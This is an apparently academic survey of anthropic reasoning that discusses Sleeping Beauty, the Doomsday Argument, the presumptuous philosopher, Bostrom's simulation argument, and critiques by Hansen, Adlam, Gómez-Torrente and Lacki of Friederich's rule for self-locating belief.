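The philosopher David Lewis, a halfer, held that Beauty should give 1/2 to heads and split the other half between the two tails awakenings. If the researchers then tell her that it is Monday, she rules out one of the tails awakenings and her confidence in heads rises to 2/3. These are the same numbers as in the Doomsday Argument, with awakenings in place of trillions of people. The result is hard to accept because the researchers could instead toss the coin on Monday night. Beauty would then be 2/3 confident that a fair coin not yet tossed would land heads.

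This easily becomes something like Adam's hunting technique. Suppose Beauty wants heads and can choose beforehand how many times the researchers will wake her after tails. If she chooses a thousand, then by Lewis's reasoning she assigns each of those awakenings a probability of 1/2000. When she learns that it is Monday, her confidence in heads rises to 1000/1001, although the coin has not yet been tossed.

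In *Choosing Beauty*, Friederich (2016) devised a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem in which Lewis's answer yields credences "as if agents had bizarre causal powers". He proposes a general requirement that no approach to such problems should yield credences of this kind, and he says it gives plausible results in all the most-discussed cases. The paper appeared in *Logique et Analyse* in 2017, and Friederich reused some of it in the book.

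Friederich therefore rejects Lewis's answer, but his requirement alone doesn't establish that 1/3 is correct. "Double halfers" say that Beauty should give heads 1/2 both when she wakes and after she learns that it is Monday. They avoid the strange prediction about the coin, but they have to explain why learning the day doesn't change her confidence as Bayes' theorem would suggest.

An answer of 1/3 best fits Friederich's other commitments, although this is an inference from his treatment of the dungeon, where the prisoner updates by ordinary Bayesian conditioning when she learns the colour of her cell. If Beauty does the same and gives heads a probability h on waking, her probability for heads should become h / (h + (1 − h)/2) when she learns that it is Monday. This equals 1/2 only if h is 1/3.

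BIC doesn't supply that number. If the candidates are awakenings, then under the rule Beauty could be in one awakening if the coin landed heads and in either of two if it landed tails. Using the coin's 1/2 as the third-person probability of heads in Friederich's central equation gives Lewis's answer, along with the 2/3 on Monday. To avoid this, Friederich has to say that 1/2 is right for someone who knows that it is Sunday or Monday, and that Beauty has different background information when she wakes. This fits his advice to ask what evidence a probability is based on, but it makes the "third-person" probability of a coin toss depend on whether Beauty knows what day it is.

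Answers to the two puzzles tend to be linked. Dieks argues that thirders are committed to thinking the Doomsday Argument ineffective, while halfers should agree that doom is imminent. He thinks the halfers are wrong. Bradley, in *Four Problems about Self-Locating Belief*, accepts the same link but defends both the Doomsday Argument and the halfer position. Philosophers continue to raise new objections to Lewis's halfer view. In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) supposes that Beauty dreams. While dreaming, she assigns heads a probability of 1/2, and when she updates on being woken today, that probability falls below 1/2. Ackermans argues for this using only principles that Lewis's followers accept.

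### Hansen's alternative

Hansen thinks Bradley is wrong to assume from the start that you would exist. He calls this assumption "existential bias". Bradley compares the Doomsday Argument to drawing a ball at random from an urn. The urn contains either one small ball or one small ball and one large one, and drawing the small ball favours the first possibility by two to one. Hansen objects that a draw from an urn always produces one of the balls in it, whereas you might not have existed at all.

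To avoid it, he models the situation as if Nature independently chose how many people there will be and which possible person you are. You exist only if the two choices match.

| Total number of people | Your place | Before you count your existence | After "I exist" | After "I am in the first trillion" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion | First trillion | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| One trillion | Second trillion | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
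| Two trillion | First trillion | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Two trillion | Second trillion | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |

Learning that you exist raises the probability of the larger total from 1/2 to 2/3, and learning your birth rank returns it to 1/2. The same table works for Sleeping Beauty if you replace the totals with heads and tails, the places with Monday and Tuesday, and existing with being awake. Beauty assigns heads a probability of 1/3 when she wakes and 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday. Hansen notes that combining SSA and SIA gives the same results.

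Hansen and Friederich agree that someone who knows her birth rank should keep even odds, and both reject Lewis's answer to Sleeping Beauty. Hansen still counts Friederich among his opponents. He answers "all of it!" to the question of what evidence one may use in Bayesian updating, and says that Bradley, Bostrom, Friederich and others answer differently.

Friederich uses everything we know by default, and for the Doomsday Argument he can keep all of it, so this description of him is misleading. Hansen, by contrast, starts by removing your birth rank and even the fact that you exist, keeping only the fact that you might have existed. He then adds the removed facts back one at a time.

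Hansen can fairly say that Friederich never gives existence any weight as evidence. Friederich treats your existence as background knowledge from the start, so it can't favour one theory over another. Hansen holds that a fact you are certain of may still have been improbable, and that you should ask how improbable it was under each theory.

Friederich's doubts about thin background information apply strongly to Hansen's starting point, which is not knowing whether you exist, because nobody can be in that position. Hansen replies that similar reasoning is harmless with dice, since even if you know that a die landed on six, you can ask what you should have thought knowing only that the result was even. But we know the chances of a die, whereas the chance that you in particular would exist depends on Hansen's picture of Nature assigning souls to possible bodies. He grants that the picture is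 metaphysically implausible but defends it as adequate for modelling.

### The presumptuous philosopher

The disagreement matters in practice when you can't learn anything that would move the odds back. In Hansen's version of Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher case, scientists have established that the history of the universe will contain either 10²⁴ or 10³⁶ subjects, and their evidence favours neither number. A philosopher says that more research is unnecessary because our existence makes the larger number practically certain.

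Under Friederich's equation the odds stay even, but Hansen accepts the philosopher's conclusion that they are a trillion to one in favour of the larger hypothesis, because it has 10¹² times as many subjects.

He argues that refusing to shift is the presumptuous choice. To keep the odds even, you have to think that your own existence was just as probable with 10²⁴ subjects as with 10³⁶. You can't think the same about everyone else in the larger universe, because most of them couldn't exist in a universe with only 10²⁴ subjects. So you are treating yourself as especially likely to exist. Hansen compares this with the old belief that our planet was at the centre of the solar system.

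Hansen also has an argument that doesn't require you to imagine your own non-existence. He imagines a perfectly rational being that exists necessarily, started with priors you approve of, and is certain to find out if you are created. Before then, Hansen says, the being should think your creation a trillion times more probable on the larger hypothesis, because otherwise it would be giving you special treatment. When it finds out that you exist, it shifts toward the larger hypothesis by that factor. Its evidence includes all of yours, so you should adopt its credences.

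This works if the being thinks of you as one ticket in a lottery among all possible people, but not if he thinks of you as the child of particular parents on Earth and both hypotheses guarantee that those parents have that child. He then expects your arrival equally under either hypothesis, so he learns nothing from it about the size of the universe. Friederich's full background information identifies you as that particular child, so Friederich need not accept that he is claiming a privilege.

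The case is harder for Friederich if the scientists learn something new. Suppose they start with even odds and later discover that fewer than 10²⁴ subjects have lived so far, so they are among the first 10²⁴. This was certain on the smaller hypothesis, but had a probability of one in a trillion on the larger one if they began with equal probabilities of being each subject. By Friederich's equation and ordinary conditioning, they should be almost certain that the universe is the smaller one, which is the Doomsday Argument again. Friederich can't reply that they knew their place in history all along. On Hansen's view, the discovery moves the odds from a trillion to one in favor of the larger universe back to even.

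Hansen cites an unpublished manuscript by David Manley, who found that Bostrom's and Bradley's principles give equally presumptuous results in a slightly altered version of the presumptuous philosopher case. *Alternatives to the self-indication assumption are doomed* (2024) argues that any view other than SIA must accept the Doomsday Argument as sound. Friederich's rule is a partial counterexample, since it blocks the argument for people who already know when they live. For people who find out later, he could have them reassess both theories from scratch, but then their old and new credences would not be related by Bayes' theorem. Or he could say that even odds were wrong for the scientists while they didn't know their place, as he seems to need to say for Beauty. In that case, the presumptuous philosopher would have been right to tell them to favour the larger universe by a trillion to one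 from the start.

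## Simulated observers and the case for equal probabilities

The Doomsday Argument only works if you set aside your knowledge of the date, whereas the simulation argument starts from the idea that you may not know whether you are living in a computer simulation. In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious. He estimates that an advanced civilisation could run huge numbers of "ancestor-simulations", each containing the entire mental history of humankind.

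Suppose that a fraction f_P of civilisations like ours reach that stage, that a fraction f_I of those want to run ancestor-simulations, and that the interested ones run N each on average. Then the proportion of people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N) / (f_P × f_I × N + 1)

If f_P and f_I are both 1% and N is a million, the proportion is 100/101, or about 99%. N could be far larger, so Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations become able to run such simulations, almost none of those that do are interested in running them, or almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

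Bostrom uses a "bland" principle of indifference to get from this proportion to a conclusion about you. If you know that nine in ten people with human-type experiences live in simulations, and you have no information that bears on whether you are one of them, you should be 90% confident that you are. He compares this to carrying a stretch of junk DNA that has no noticeable effect. If you know what percentage of the population carries it, your confidence that you do should equal that percentage until you take a DNA test, even though all these people have different minds.

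### Which simulated people count

One objection is that the proportion of people who are simulated depends on who is in the reference class. Suppose that 1,000 original people ever live, 100 of them in the early twenty-first century, and that later generations simulate another 1,000 people, 900 of them in a simulated early twenty-first century. If the reference class includes everyone, half of its members are simulated, but if it includes only people who seem to live in the early twenty-first century, 90% are.

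Friederich doesn't mention simulations in his 2017 paper, so applying BIC to them is an inference from his rule. You can't rule out being one of the 900 simulated people whose world looks like yours, though you can rule out being a simulated ancient Roman or someone whose simulators have told her what she is. That leaves 900 simulated candidates and 100 original ones, so the probability that you are simulated is 90%. As in the dungeon, it doesn't matter that the 900 have different memories from yours, so long as you don't know which lives the simulators chose.

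In *Simulation Expectation*, Thomas (2021) arrives at nearly the same class, namely people who seem to live on a minor variant of twenty-first-century Earth. Your name and address don't seem relevant to whether you are simulated.

BIC doesn't specify how to count the candidates, though. *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class* (2013) assumes that duplicate simulations count as separate observers. Thomas weights people by time, so someone who exists for five years counts five times as much as someone who exists for one. If simulators ran our century mostly in one-minute bursts, these methods would give very different proportions.

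In the Doomsday Argument, BIC could restore the date to D₀, but here no information has been removed from D₀. Bostrom draws the same contrast, saying that his principle applies only when you don't know which group you belong to. So BIC resolves the objection about the reference class but doesn't change the 90% figure.

The 90% applies if the theory with all these simulations is true. Suppose you think it equally probable that the same 100 original people exist but nobody ever simulates anyone. Friederich's equation then gives a probability of 45% that you are simulated. SIA gives 9/11, or about 82%, because the first theory has ten times as many candidates.

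Thomas gives an argument that doesn't require confidence that the proportion is high. Given an indifference principle, the odds that you are simulated are at least as high as the *expected* ratio of simulated to original people in your class, calculated assuming that you are original. If, on that assumption, the ratio has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a million to one, the expected ratio is at least a thousand to one, and you are almost certainly simulated.

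Friederich's question about background information matters a great deal here. Suppose the only alternative is that there are no simulations. If someone who knows she is original should give the theory with simulations a probability of one in a thousand, his equation implies that she should have given it 99.9% before she knew that. If one in a thousand is the right estimate for someone who doesn't know whether she is original, her probability of being simulated is only about 0.1%. We usually estimate what our descendants will do while assuming that we are original, which fits Thomas's argument. But we have little practice in estimating it without that assumption.

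### When the evidence takes sides

In the example with 1,000 people of each kind, the result varies with D₀:

| What D₀ contains | Simulated candidates | Original candidates | Probability that you are simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that you are a person | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| That your world looks like the early twenty-first century | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| The same, plus details ten times as probable for original people | 900 | 100 | 47% |
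| That you are a biological human in the early twenty-first century | 0 | 100 | 0% |

The last row fits the view, held by some philosophers, that your evidence consists of what you know, and not just of how things appear to you. If you are an original person, you may know that you have biological hands. Your simulated counterpart has the same experiences and makes the same claim, but her claim is false, so she doesn't know it. The two of you would then have different reference classes, though neither of you could tell from her experiences which class was hers.

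BIC can't settle this, because it starts from a given D₀. Friederich says that our D₀ plainly includes the fact that we live on Earth. That would exclude people on a simulated planet if a simulated planet isn't Earth, but he was discussing Jovians, so it would be unfair to read much into the remark.

*Anomalous Observers* considers another way to exclude simulated people, based on the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument about brains in vats. According to this argument, when a simulated person says "computer simulation", she means the simulations inside her own world, so she is right to say that she isn't one. The paper replies that simulated and biological people mean the same thing by "I am a computer simulation".

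The third row of the table shows a failure of neutrality. Thomas discusses a similar worry from the philosopher Brian Weatherson. We seem to know that the universe is billions of years old and mostly lifeless, and it would be surprising if someone simulated all that instead of "just the good bits". If original people are ten times as likely as simulated people to have such evidence, odds of 9:1 in favour of being simulated become 9:10. But if simulated people outnumber original ones by a million to one, the odds in favour of being simulated are still 100,000:1.

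Thomas also supplies a test, which Friederich's neutrality condition lacked. A class is "admissible" if, given that you belong to it and the ratio of simulated to original people in it, the rest of your evidence is equally probable whether or not you are simulated. Thomas illustrates this with a hundred hospital patients whose blood is type A or type B. The proportion of each type in the group is a good guide to your own type unless you know, for example, that your mother had type B.

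### Bertrand's paradox

Even if the evidence is neutral, it isn't obvious why the probabilities should be equal. In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) argues that no way of assigning them is rationally compelling. Her argument concerns "pure" self-locating uncertainty, in which the facts about the world are settled but you don't know which of several observers with identical experiences you are. Waking up without knowing the time is only superficially similar, because biological processes determined when you woke and somebody else could estimate the time in the same way.

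Adlam's argument draws on Bertrand's paradox, in which the general principle of indifference gives different results depending on how you divide up the possibilities. Her example is a needle that falls on a wooden floor and may cross a crack between two boards. You could treat all angles of the needle as equally probable, or all distances that it might span across the boards. If the needle is as long as the boards are wide, the probability that it crosses a crack is about 64% under the first assumption and 50% under the second.

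Which of these answers is right depends on how people drop the needle. If they don't aim, all angles are about equally probable, and you can check this by experiment. If they aim at the cracks, you need a different distribution. So when indifference works, it's because it matches a physical process.

But while physical processes produce all the observers, no further process makes you one observer rather than another. Adlam concludes that you may divide your probability among them however you like, as long as the numbers are consistent.

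Bostrom claimed that his principle escapes Bertrand's paradox because it concerns only which observer you are, which leaves no choice about how to divide the possibilities. Adlam discusses a similar defence by the philosopher David Builes and replies that specifying a division doesn't justify it. A "Die Principle" that always gave each side of a die equal probability would also specify a division, but it would fail for loaded dice.

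Adlam doesn't think Bostrom's betting argument helps either, because it shows only how to maximise the whole group's winnings. In one of her examples, five copies of a person are given the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 and, while unconscious, are fed in proportion to those numbers. When they wake, each bets on her own number. If they want as many copies as possible to win, they should all bet on 1. If they care about copies in proportion to their mass, they should all bet on 10, because that copy outweighs the two numbered 1 combined. The "right" probabilities therefore depend only on whom the bettors care about. Sholey, who uses Adlam's arguments against Bostrom, adds that the group's best strategy is the best one for you only if you already assume you are a random member of the group.

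For simulations, this means that you may be confident that you are simulated or confident that you aren't, even if you know that most observers with your exact experiences are simulated. Bostrom argues against this freedom by imagining worlds in which 98%, 99%, 99.9% and so on of all people live in simulations. If everyone did, you could be certain that you did, so he concludes that your confidence should approach certainty as the proportion approaches 100%.

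Adlam responds to the reverse of this argument, in which simulated people become rarer. She says that if no one with your experiences is simulated, your certainty that you aren't simulated rests on a fact about the world, namely that such experiences are incompatible with being simulated. Even one simulated person among a thousand would make that false, so there is no reason for your confidence to approach certainty gradually rather than jump to it.

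This view is consistent but hard to accept, because it implies that someone who knew that exactly one of a billion identical observers was in a red room could rationally be almost certain that she was the one. Adlam makes a good case that physical symmetries can't justify equal probabilities here. It doesn't follow that nothing can, since the principle of assigning equal probabilities in such cases might be basic.

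Adlam objects to the claim that the distribution ξ within a theory should take any particular form, not to BIC itself. BIC only determines whom you can rule out, and she accepts that we can be certain of being among the observers compatible with our evidence. Friederich's neutrality condition doesn't answer her, because it specifies when equal probabilities would be wrong without giving a reason for them when D₀ is neutral. She quotes his book in support of her objection, where he writes that a physically privileged measure on an infinite multiverse wouldn't by itself determine what probabilities we should assign. She says the same about simply counting universes in a finite one.

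Friederich has a better reply for his dungeon example. The prisoners have different memories, so by Adlam's definition their uncertainty isn't purely self-locating. Something put a woman who grew up by the sea in one cell and not another, and it makes sense to ask how probable it was that her cell would be blue. Adlam's objection therefore has most force against exact duplicates, where Friederich's class is nearly the same as Garriga and Vilenkin's.

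The same goes for simulated people whose memories differ from yours. Adlam says in a footnote that the proportion of simulated people matters much less in this case, since you can ask directly whether your own experiences are compatible with being simulated. That doesn't seem to follow. In Bostrom's DNA example, your experiences are compatible with either carrying or not carrying the sequence, and the proportion of carriers is still your best guide to whether you carry it.

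### Modal realism

In 2021, Friederich used typicality to argue against David Lewis's modal realism, the view that every possible world is as real as ours. Gómez-Torrente's *Modal Realism and Anthropic Reasoning* (2022) reconstructs and answers the argument.

If Lewis's modal realism is right, people in a huge number of worlds reason from past to future just as we do and then find that the future doesn't resemble the past. In many other worlds, people popped into existence a second ago with false memories. Friederich treats modal realism as a multiverse theory and says it should make people with reliable reasoning and reliable memories typical. He sees no reason to think that it does, so he rejects it.

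Gómez-Torrente replies by comparing the sizes of two infinite sets, the reliable worlds and the unreliable ones. In the simplest possible worlds, each point of space and time either contains a particle or doesn't. There are 2^(2^ℵ₀) ways to fill the points (ℵ₀ is the number of whole numbers), and adding more kinds of matter or changing the geometry doesn't increase this number. He argues that both sets have this size, so people like us are neither a majority nor a minority. Since we can establish this independently through metaphysics, he sees no reason to insist that a true theory must make us a majority, whatever physicists may assume about their own multiverses.

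This weakens the refutation of Lewis, but it doesn't give a modal realist much reason to trust her memory, because knowing that two infinite sets are the same size isn't enough to work out how probable it is that you are in one of them.

The dispute doesn't affect BIC. If D₀ covers only how things seem to you, people with false memories just like yours are in your class, and both philosophers could agree on that. They disagree about how to treat an infinite class, for which BIC provides no measure. Gómez-Torrente also distinguishes SSA from the demand that we be in the majority. He considers SSA weaker and, in some form, reasonable.

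### Lacki's alternative

In *The Noonday Argument*, Lacki (2021; journal version 2023) keeps probabilities about who you are but limits how they can be used. Lacki is an astronomer with Breakthrough Listen, a search for extraterrestrial intelligence, and Doomsday reasoning would nearly rule out the large interstellar civilisations that such a search might find. He thinks it also leads to solipsism, because if every additional distinguishable observer counts against a theory, the best theory is that you are the only observer.

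In Friederich's method, you first describe each physical theory in enough detail to say what would be observed at each place. For each place you might be, you then work out provisional credences in the theories. Facts about who or where you are determine how much weight each set of credences gets. When you learn more about your location, the weights change, but the location doesn't directly count for or against any theory.

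The weights resemble Friederich's ξ, and Lacki calls them a probabilistic reference class. But Friederich multiplies ξ by the probability of the theory, so a discovery about who you are can change the odds between theories. Under Lacki's method, it seems that scientists who discover they are among the first 10²⁴ subjects would not have to become almost certain that the universe is the smaller one. He does accept that the Doomsday Argument works for an outside observer who samples a population.

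### Reception of the 2017 paper

Few works appear to reply directly to Friederich's rule. The paper's entry on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists only one work that cites it, a 2019 article by Friederich himself on the inverse gambler's fallacy, though such lists are often incomplete. The critics who name him mostly discuss other topics. Adlam quotes his view of measures, and Gómez-Torrente answers his case against Lewis. Hansen comes closer to addressing the rule by objecting to how Friederich treats evidence.

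Dàvila (2026) addresses the same problem independently in *A critical analysis of cosmological typicality and the anthropic principle*, which cites Lacki but not Friederich. He argues that the physicist Steven Weinberg's prediction of the cosmological constant depends on an unargued choice about self-location. Weinberg weighted each value of the constant by the number of observers who would find it. One could instead weight each value by the probability that at least one observer exists, and then additional observers wouldn't automatically make a value more probable.

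*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) warns against making the class too narrow for the question. Suppose Alice, who is Welsh, wants to infer from her own case what proportion of people in the UK are Welsh. Her reference class has to be at least as big as the UK's population. If it contains only Alice, the size of the population drops out of the calculation and she gets the wrong answer. Under BIC, she would have to leave her nationality and anything else that reveals it out of D₀, just as cosmologists have to leave out the measured value of the cosmological constant.
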